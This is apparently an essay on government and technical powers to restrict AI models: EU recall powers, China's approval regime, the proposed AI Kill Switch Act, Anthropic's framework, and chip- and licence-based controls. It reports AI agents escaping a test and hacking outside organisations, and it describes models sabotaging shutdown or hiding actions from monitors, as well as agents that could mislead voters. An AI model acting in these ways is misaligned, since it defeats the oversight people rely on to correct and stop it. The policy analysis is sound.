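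The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and has used the milder ones first. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman who was asked about OpenAI's runaway agents said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

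In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. No order to restrict or recall a model had become public by early December.

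The investigation may show whether the recall power extends to models in testing. Article 93 applies to models on the market, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. If it doesn't, the Commission could recall a model that millions of people use safely but not a more dangerous one that its developer hadn't released.

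### China's approval before launch

China comes closer to licensing. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services that are offered to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, companies need the Cyberspace Administration's acceptance before they launch. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt. After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop the model from producing it, retrain the model if necessary and report the problem. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

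A Chinese technical standard from 2024 required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and at most 5 percent of a set that it should. The second limit protects users from excessive caution, which neither Article 93 nor the American order does.

But the regulators also decide what belongs in each set. The Interim Measures require content to reflect "core socialist values", so a model can fail for discussing politics freely. An agency that approves models before launch can use that power for any purpose, including censorship, and users never see the models or answers it prevented.

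### The AI Kill Switch Act

American legislators have also proposed a recall power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, if a company offers them through a hosted service or something similar and earns at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

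The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to use that ability. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut a model down
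- a model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

A model that hid one harmless action from its monitor would meet the list's definition of an incident, though the order would have to be "proportionate" to it. But if researchers found a way to make a model plan attacks on hospitals, the Secretary could do nothing until a listed incident had happened. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds more preventive than the bill's text. The bill does direct the Secretary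 to consider requiring graduated tools, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability, for a credible risk, but the Secretary could order a company to use them only after an incident.

The bill may not even cover the attack on Hugging Face, which Lieu has cited as a reason to pass it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so an agent that has escaped is arguably no longer being red-teamed. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could argue that the attack is still excluded.

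A company that disobeyed an order could, after notice and a hearing, face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Breaking the bill's other rules could cost up to $2 million a day. After 30 days, the higher penalty would reach $600 million, about what the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, $20 million is more than 14 times its daily revenue from the technology.

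The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. This process would be much faster than the Makena dispute, and would give the company more recourse than Commerce's letter offered Anthropic. However, the order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. Customers would be notified but would have no right to petition.

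*The Law of Stop* warned that any mechanism that can shut a model down is also a target. An intruder who took over the switch could cut off every hospital that relied on the model. The bill doesn't specify how companies should protect the switch or check that an order is genuine, though the department could cover both in its rules.

Lieu has publicly stressed the opposite danger, telling CNBC in August that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That is a reason to accept the risk of a hijacked switch, but it doesn't make the switch safer. The bill's text is a slightly better answer to the objection, because it leaves the switch with the developer instead of giving the government direct control, and requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure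 and the use of backup systems. Developers of hosted models can also shut them down already, as Anthropic did within hours in June, so for these models the bill would add little for an attacker to exploit. The danger would be greater if the bill led companies to build remote shutdown into agents running on their customers' own computers.

The bill hasn't become law. Its official text is still the version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

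### Restricting one capability under ordinary law

A government doesn't always need special powers over AI. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in model, Grok, to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. Some of the pictures showed children.

Several governments responded in January using laws unrelated to model licensing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general ordered Grok's developer to stop producing the images. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. In mid-January, X said it had stopped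 Grok on its platform from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The model's other abilities remained available.

The result was fairly precise, although the methods varied. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok even for people who used it for homework, whereas the other authorities pursued the illegal images and let the company decide how to prevent them. The EU later wrote a specific rule, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

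Ordinary law worked reasonably well here because the harm was public and the victims could recognise themselves. But it acted only after the images had spread, too late for the people in them. Waiting for victims would be a much worse policy for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Plaintiffs can also use ordinary law to make much broader demands. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. A court would at least hear evidence from both sides and give reasons. But it would decide whether five companies may continue a whole line of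 research under a law about business conduct, and its order wouldn't bind their foreign rivals.

### Amodei's bounded power

Amodei called for a narrower blocking power shortly before the June order. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants an outside body to test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, and the law would have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

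Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would publish their test results and hire an independent evaluator. An agency could then seek a remedy in four situations:

- the developer failed to complete or publish the required reports
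- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator didn't have enough time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

The remedies range from fines to a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, a limit on the use of existing ones. The framework offers several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders itself. It could take temporary measures against imminent dangers, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them. It also couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike.

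Barring the agency from acting on its own assessment protects developers from a hostile official, but it leaves the agency dependent on the evaluators. If the evaluator and the developer both miss a danger that government scientists have found, the agency can't use that finding. Anthropic recognises that developers may shop for lenient evaluators and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which would help. An agency could also have a limited right to ask for a second evaluation when it has evidence of its own.

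Suppose an outside laboratory finds a jailbreak that makes a hosted model plan attacks on hospital networks, and nobody has used it yet. The powers would work very differently:

| | Could the government restrict the model? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No, it could only ask | The developer |
| Article 93 | Yes, if it thought this necessary and appropriate | The European Commission |
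| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because no covered incident has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security, if one had |
| Anthropic's framework, with court enforcement | Only if a risk assessment or independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe | A judge |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's proposal regulatory capture, meaning an industry shaping the rules to suit itself. It compares Anthropic to a maker of new medicines that designs an approval process so expensive that no one can sell cheap copies. Anthropic would certainly find the rules easier to afford than a company that had just crossed the threshold. But the threshold exempts the small companies that regulatory capture is normally meant to exclude, and Anthropic would be among the first to face a ban. A more serious problem is that a small company could train a dangerous model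 and escape the rules until it became rich enough to cross the threshold.

### What American law would allow

No American agency can create a licensing scheme for AI on its own authority. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Court struck down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because Congress had not clearly given such permission. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher doubt that the Defense Production Act would provide that permission, because Congress designed it to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market. Lawfare argued after the June order that Congress should set standards and a process if officials are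 going to switch frontier models on and off.

The First Amendment would also shape the scheme. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, and probably the text that people produce with a model, but probably not the weights. A licence could therefore count as a prior restraint on speech, like the encryption licences in Bernstein's case. Courts accept some prior restraints, such as permits for marches, if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and makes the government justify a refusal.

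Current American proposals would only partly pass that test. A compulsory version of Executive Order 14409 would struggle to meet the requirement for clear standards, because the order's threshold is secret. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for a quick answer to a company's petition, but it treats the petition as denied if the Secretary doesn't respond, which is hard to reconcile with requiring the government to justify itself.

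The purpose of a restriction also matters, because courts are most suspicious of rules aimed at particular subjects. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is arguably one. To defend it, the government would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the test restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think this is possible. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid even peaceful legal training for terrorist groups, without proof that those groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher are less confident that the government could defend rules meant to prevent a loss of control of AI, since a court might find that danger too speculative. They wrote this in 2025, and a year of runaway agents has probably made the danger easier to prove.

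Mark and Scher consider slow rulemaking the largest obstacle to licensing. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. If every stage runs to its limit, the process takes 240 days, or 360 for a complex rule with a 180-day comment period, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Congress can shorten the process, and agencies can skip parts of it in an emergency. Congress could also save time by writing the basic standard into the law and leaving the agency to apply it to each model, since a decision about one company's product doesn't need a new general rule.

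### When is it worth making every model wait?

Licensing delays every model to catch the dangerous ones, while a recall power lets developers release every model without that delay but leaves a dangerous one in use until somebody notices. Suppose a review delays each model by *d* days and an ordinary model does *b* good per day. Suppose also that a share *q* of models are dangerous, a review would catch a share *s* of those, a recall takes effect after *t* days, and a dangerous model does *h* harm per day. Licensing then does better than recall if *s* × *q* × *t* × *h* is greater than *d* × *b*.

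Suppose, using invented figures, that a review takes 60 days and catches every dangerous model, that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that a recall takes five days. The left side is then 0.25*h* and the right side is 60*b*, so licensing is worthwhile only if a dangerous model does more than 240 times as much harm per day as an ordinary one does good. If the review catches only half of the dangerous models, the threshold rises to 480 times.

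Few harms would meet that standard. A pandemic would, because one successful attempt to start one during those five days could kill millions, and no recall could undo it. Fraud and bad advice wouldn't, because a recall can stop them before they add up to much. That so few harms qualify supports Amodei's idea of limiting the power to a handful of catastrophic risks. Testing a model during development is also valuable, because *d* can then be close to zero. A recall also depends on someone still controlling access to the model, so the case for prior approval is stronger when a developer plans to publish the weights.

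### Can a government agency judge models well and fairly?

A government has some advantages that no developer can match, because voters can remove it and its rules can bind careless developers within the country as well as careful ones. These advantages apply more to a published law than to an official's decision based on secret evidence. After the June order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States had shown it could stop a model but had no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should trigger the decision.

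Expertise is scarcer. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Outside testing of Fable 5 took just over 1,000 hours, which 36 people could match in about a week if they did nothing else. The unit could therefore examine one model thoroughly, but it would struggle with several developers that each release new versions every few months. It also has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies.

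An agency without enough experts depends on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the type only after many other countries had. The certificate gave passengers false assurance, and the agency was slow to act against an aircraft it had approved. One remedy is to give the powers of approval and recall to different bodies, so that the officials who order a withdrawal don't have to admit their own mistake.

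Politicians can also use power over models to reward friends and punish critics. Trump raised suspicions of favouritism when he scaled back his executive order after people in the industry objected, and Anthropic's treatment in June raised suspicions of punishment. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that tight controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems. The best protection against favouritism is probably a duty to test comparable models in the same way and publish the reasons for treating any of them differently. Officials who restricted one model over a flaw would then have to explain why they had not restricted a rival with the same flaw.

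Aircraft law also lets anyone propose an equally safe alternative way to comply with a mandatory airworthiness directive, an option the AI proposals lack. An airline might offer more frequent inspections, for example, and keep its aircraft flying until a new part arrives. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a hospital would only receive notice that it was losing its model. If the law let it apply for an exception, it could offer to keep the model on an isolated network, with named users and a record of every request, while the developer repaired the fault.

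## Can restrictions be enforced through chips and cloud computing?

A legal power to restrict a model achieves little against a company that ignores it or a thief who runs a stolen copy. But every copy needs chips to run on, so some researchers propose enforcing restrictions through *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run models. Girish Sastry and colleagues made the case for this in 2024. Compute is detectable, because large data centres need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas anyone can copy a leaked file. It is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

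These properties are most useful before a model exists. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, which gives a government time to find and interrupt the project. Once somebody has the weights, the number of chips they need depends on how much they want to use the model.

### One server or thousands

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and its owner stores each one in 4 bits. The model then takes up 4 trillion bits, which is 500 GB at 8 bits per byte. A single server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold the whole model and leave 140 GB for the text it is working on.

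Speed varies with the model and the hardware, so these figures are illustrative. If the server produces 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, it produces 86.4 million a day. If a thorough search of one program for security flaws takes a million tokens, an intruder with this server could search 86 programs a day. A public service with 100 million daily users who each need 5,000 tokens would need 500 billion tokens a day, which would take about 5,800 such servers, with more than 46,000 chips.

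Compute controls can limit how widely people use a model, but they can't take a capability away from someone who already has the weights. A government can find a company that uses 46,000 chips and cut it off, but it has little hope of finding one server that someone with stolen weights may have rented for an afternoon under a false name. Compute controls would therefore do more against mass surveillance or national-scale fraud than against one person who needs a single set of instructions for a biological weapon.

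The developer of a hosted model can restrict it without chip-level controls. For these models, compute controls are mainly a backup in case the developer refuses to act or loses control of the weights.

| Mechanism | Who controls it | What it could do to a deployed model | Position in the US, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Cloud companies, under government rules | Keep some customers from renting chips to run it | Required of overseas data centres |
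| Refusal to host | Cloud companies | Remove it from one company's chips | Possible now, within the terms of the contract |
| Location reports | Whoever runs the checking servers | Nothing directly, but they can reveal smuggled chips | A bill before Congress |
| Renewable licences | Whoever holds the signing key | Stop the chips it runs on | Research and prototypes |
| Workload limits | Whoever sets the limits built into the chip | Cap how much it runs, or which model runs | Research and prototypes |

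### What cloud companies can do

From 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security held that export controls didn't cover cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that needed a licence to import certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country without one. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department control who uses chips over the internet as well as where they are shipped.

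The Bureau of Industry and Security found another way to close much of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November. Anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Because the licence applies to the chips, the bureau can control the rental without classing it as an export. A data centre that takes on one of these customers later needs a licence at that point, and it has to check who owns its customers, directly or indirectly. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

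The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip with 80 GB of memory, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The eight-chip server in the example reaches about 1 percent of that. A Chinese company could rent 94 of these servers from one data centre and run a copy of the model on each without triggering the rule.

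The threshold covers one data centre, or several networked to work as a unit. That suits training, in which the chips must constantly exchange results. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a customer could apparently rent 90 servers from each of several unrelated companies and stay below the threshold with each one. The same rule formally removed the unenforced entry for model weights from the control list.

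Congress is also considering a lighter measure, a bipartisan bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

All of this depends on where a customer comes from. The checks would do nothing about an American criminal who rents an American server.

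Cloud companies can also refuse to host a model, which is simpler and needs no new law. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, in January 2021 over violent posts, and Parler stayed offline for about a month until it found another host. Large AI developers often rent from several cloud companies, so one company's refusal would probably disrupt their service but not end it. A small company with one supplier would be much more vulnerable. The biggest cloud companies also sell their own models or own stakes in developers, which gives them a commercial interest in whom they refuse.

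### Chips that report their location

Smuggling undermines any rule about who may own chips, so American legislators want exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The main method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a "landmark" server in a known place. The chip signs the message with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 km away. If a smuggler moves the chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km, the round trip to a server in Singapore will take at least 38 milliseconds. Delaying the answer would only make the chip look farther away, so to fake a closer location, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a machine near the server.

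A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The missing pings would be suspicious, but someone would still have to find the chip. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, therefore recommends combining these pings with physical inspections. It rates this combination above alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. The system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, although CSET warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. The report also recommends that a certified third party run the servers and that a single body track where each chip should be, even after several resales.

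The operator of such a system could raise an alarm but couldn't stop a chip. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, has the same limit. A defence of the bill by its supporters, also titled *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause under which the bill can't be read to require anything that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". If that clause from a 2025 text survives, the act could help the government find a smuggled server, but officials would have to seize the server to stop the model running on it.

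According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the March 2026 version of the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after it becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose among several methods, including pings and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, reasonably objects that data centres can move smuggled chips out beforehand if they know when inspectors are coming. Inspections at random times would be harder to evade.

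Chipmakers dispute whether the technology is ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Both statements could be true if Nvidia can build the mechanism but nobody has yet shown that it works across hundreds of thousands of chips and against determined smugglers.

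The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's momentum to the indictment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November.

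### Chips that need permission to run

Researchers have designed chips that someone could switch off. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a method called offline licensing. The chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a small file that sets a computing budget and an expiry date, and it stops when it reaches either limit. An authority signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. The check needs no internet connection, so taking the chip offline doesn't avoid it.

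The length of a licence determines how quickly a restriction takes effect. With 30-day licences, an operator who loses permission the day after a renewal can keep running the model for 29 more days. One-day licences would stop that operator by the next day, but if the authority's system failed for longer than a day, every hospital that depended on licensed chips would lose its models too.

Workload limits are more selective. A governor built into the chip could enforce a maximum that no licence can exceed. A related technique, workload attestation, produces signed evidence of which model ran and how much computing it used. Chandra and colleagues describe these mechanisms as prototypes. Neither the November rule nor the Chip Security Act requires them, and data centres are full of chips without these controls. Even if a law required licences on new chips tomorrow, licensed chips would take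 years to make up most of the world's computing power.

### A vote on an agent's running time

*Resourced Authority* proposes using licensed chips to give the people an AI agent affects a say in whether it runs. For example, an agent might allocate electricity on a city's grid. Before each operating period, verified residents receive a special currency that they can spend on authorising the agent or halting it. The agent receives none of this currency. If enough people support the agent, the authority issues a licence naming the model, its computing budget and the dates. The agent runs until the licence expires, and then the vote starts again.

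The scheme gives more weight to broad support than to a few large contributions. For each side, it adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total:

*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₘ*)²

Chandra and colleagues give an example in which five supporters contribute 4 each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters are ahead, with a score of (5 × 2)² = 100 to the opponent's 6² = 36, even though they spent only 20 in total. The formula works only if nobody can vote twice. If the opponent posed as nine people who gave 4 each, the opponent would win with a score of (9 × 2)² = 324.

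Besides winning a majority on this measure, supporters must reach a minimum score and lead by a set margin, which is larger for starting an agent than for letting it continue. Approved agents with more support get more computing, up to a safety ceiling that outside experts set and no vote can raise. The deployer posts a bond, which goes to the people harmed if an independent process confirms that the agent did damage. In return, the deployer's liability is limited to the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence.

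The paper proves that people in this model do best by contributing early. They also do best by spending only on the side they favour, though for supporters this holds only if their stakes and bonuses are small relative to what they gain. Finally, the paper proves that the agent gets its licence exactly when the weighted support passes the thresholds. This last proof assumes that everyone knows how much the agent helps or harms everyone else, which would not be true in any real city. It also excludes outcomes in which nobody takes part.

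So far this is theory. The paper offers proofs and worked examples, but it assumes the licensed chips and a reliable way to verify that each voter is a different person. It also leaves open the problem that a capable agent, unlike a bridge or other ordinary public project, could flatter, mislead or perform well for the voters who decide whether it runs.

In the paper's account of a single period, the deployer sets the minimum score and the margins, which looks like a mistake. If a regulator imposed the scheme on an unwilling company, the company could choose thresholds it was sure to pass.

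Chandra and colleagues limit the proposal to agents that have an identifiable community and reversible effects, such as one used in a shared scientific laboratory. They rule out weapons, consumer chatbots and anything that could cause a catastrophe. Within those limits, the proposal has an advantage over the other mechanisms, because the people who would suffer from a bad decision would help make it. They could lift restrictions as well as impose them.

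### Who gets watched, and who gets missed?

Checking customers' identities and workloads means monitoring many people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital that runs a model on rented chips may be processing patients' records, and it won't want a cloud company inspecting them for signs of suspicious work. The usual reply is to limit checks to narrowly defined cases. The hospital's single server, for example, is far below the November rule's threshold. Attestation can also reveal which model ran without revealing what anyone asked it.

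The narrow trigger protects the hospital and an intruder with one server equally well. A government could lower the trigger to catch the intruder, but it would then have to watch almost everyone who rents a powerful server. Since single copies of a model are hard to find even then, the narrow trigger seems the better choice.

### Who should hold the keys?

Nvidia objects to controls inside chips: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It has a commercial interest in opposing them, but they do create a security risk. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to criminals, and someone who disabled the licensing system could eventually stop every chip that relied on it. Customers are also reluctant to buy a product that someone else can override, as the Clipper chip showed.

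Even if the key were never compromised, a licence requirement could concentrate power. Few companies design and make advanced chips, so one or two of them, and the governments that regulate them, could gain control over much of the world's computing. In the June 2026 dispute, foreign customers lost access to two of Anthropic's models. If their chips were licensed, a similar order could stop them from running any model, including ones they had trained themselves.

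One remedy is to divide the key so that several holders must sign each licence. Chandra and colleagues mention representatives of the affected groups as possible holders. Dividing the key works well against theft, but if *k* of *n* holders must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a licence by doing nothing. With five holders and three required signatures, a thief needs three keys, and any three holders can shut the chips down. Requiring four signatures makes theft harder, but then any two holders can shut the chips down.

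With a stop order, the chips instead keep running unless enough holders sign an order to halt them. That would be much safer for hospitals, but an operator could avoid the order by disconnecting the chips from the internet. Licences therefore make most sense for a few very large clusters, where the potential harm is greatest and the operator can afford a backup.

Dividing the key also leaves the chip designer with a good deal of power, since the designer decides which keys the chip accepts. Buyers abroad would have to trust that the chip doesn't accept another key. Governments that don't trust an American company have a strong reason to build their own chips, which would gradually weaken this form of control.

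### What a chip can't tell

A chip has even less information about a user's purpose than a classifier does, because it performs the same kind of arithmetic for a hospital engineer checking the hospital's code and for a thief checking a stolen copy. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that attestation can show which model ran and whether it stayed inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), but not whether anyone came to harm. The November rule exempts chips that run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, which creates a similar difficulty because somebody has to find out what the chips are doing.

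Defenders of compute controls can reply that chips could check that the developer's safeguards are running, and those safeguards, rather than the chips, could assess each request. For instance, a licence might allow a model to run only alongside its classifier.

A chip would recognise a model by a fingerprint computed from its weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them, and changing even one of a trillion parameters produces a different fingerprint. A list of forbidden models would therefore be useless. A list of permitted models would work, but it would turn a control meant for a few dangerous models into a licensing system for all models. A hospital or researcher who trained a model further for a legitimate purpose couldn't run the new version until whoever kept the list approved it.

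## Who can restrict a model whose weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of its authority to restrict the model passes to whoever downloads them. Suppose the hospital's security engineer, tired of refusals, downloads an open-weight model and runs it on the hospital's own servers. No outside classifier scans the source code, and nobody asks for the hospital's registration number. The hospital alone decides what the engineer may ask. An intruder who downloads the same model also avoids outside checks.

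### What the developer gives up

A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer also can't see how people use their copies or take them back. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

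| Restriction | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Works unless a jailbreak defeats it | Comes with the download, but owners can remove it |
| Developer's classifier | Checks every request | Runs only if the owner chooses to run it |
| Identity checks, closed accounts | Work as well as the developer can identify people | Disappear, unless a host applies its own |
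| Terms of use | Breaking them can cost the user access | Breaking them can lead only to a lawsuit |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Lasts | Lasts until somebody teaches it to the model |

Many people who use an open-weight model never run a copy themselves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 TB, so loading the model would take three servers with 640 GB of memory each. Most hospitals, for example, would rent access from a company that hosts the model. The host can filter requests and close accounts, much as a developer can. But whoever runs a copy can restrict only that copy, so a customer who dislikes one host's rules can use the same model through another host.

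### Licences that forbid certain uses

Ordinary open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use software for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, rejects licences that exclude particular people or fields of activity. Some developers want to publish weights and still forbid certain uses, so they use other licences. The best known are the RAIL family (Responsible AI Licenses), which covered the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and Meta's Llama licence.

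| | MIT and Apache 2.0 | RAIL licences for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion | Llama licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | A list in the licence, including harm to minors and medical advice | A separate policy, covering weapons, military use and malware, among others |
| Modified versions | May add new terms | Must keep the use restrictions | Must come with the Llama licence |
| Large companies | Same terms as everyone | Same terms as everyone | Need Meta's permission if they had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out |

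The bans can rule out responsible uses. A hospital that used BLOOM to help interpret test results would break the model's licence, however careful its doctors were, and there is no tier for verified users that it could apply to join. The Stable Diffusion licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the licensor cannot reach a copy on someone's private computer.

No well-known court ruling has enforced one of these use restrictions against somebody running a model. The nearest American precedents concern ordinary software, and they reached different results. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a programmer who gave away software for model railways could enforce the licence's conditions through copyright. A court can order a copyright infringer to stop copying and distributing the work, and even to destroy copies. In *MDY v. Blizzard*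 (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a player who broke *World of Warcraft*'s ban on bots was breaching a contract but not infringing copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying or adapting the game.

A ban on medical advice looks more like the ban on bots, so the licensor might have only a contract claim, and it would struggle to prove a financial loss from the misuse of something it gave away. Whether copyright protects weights at all is also unsettled, since an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, the licence may not bind someone who got a copy from a friend and never accepted the terms.

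Meta's experience shows the use and limits of such terms. When the weights of its first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta used copyright notices to have download tools removed from GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the weights kept circulating. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, described an intelligence tool they had built on a Llama model. Meta said this broke its rules, but it could not switch the tool off. Soon afterwards, it relaxed those rules to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for military work.

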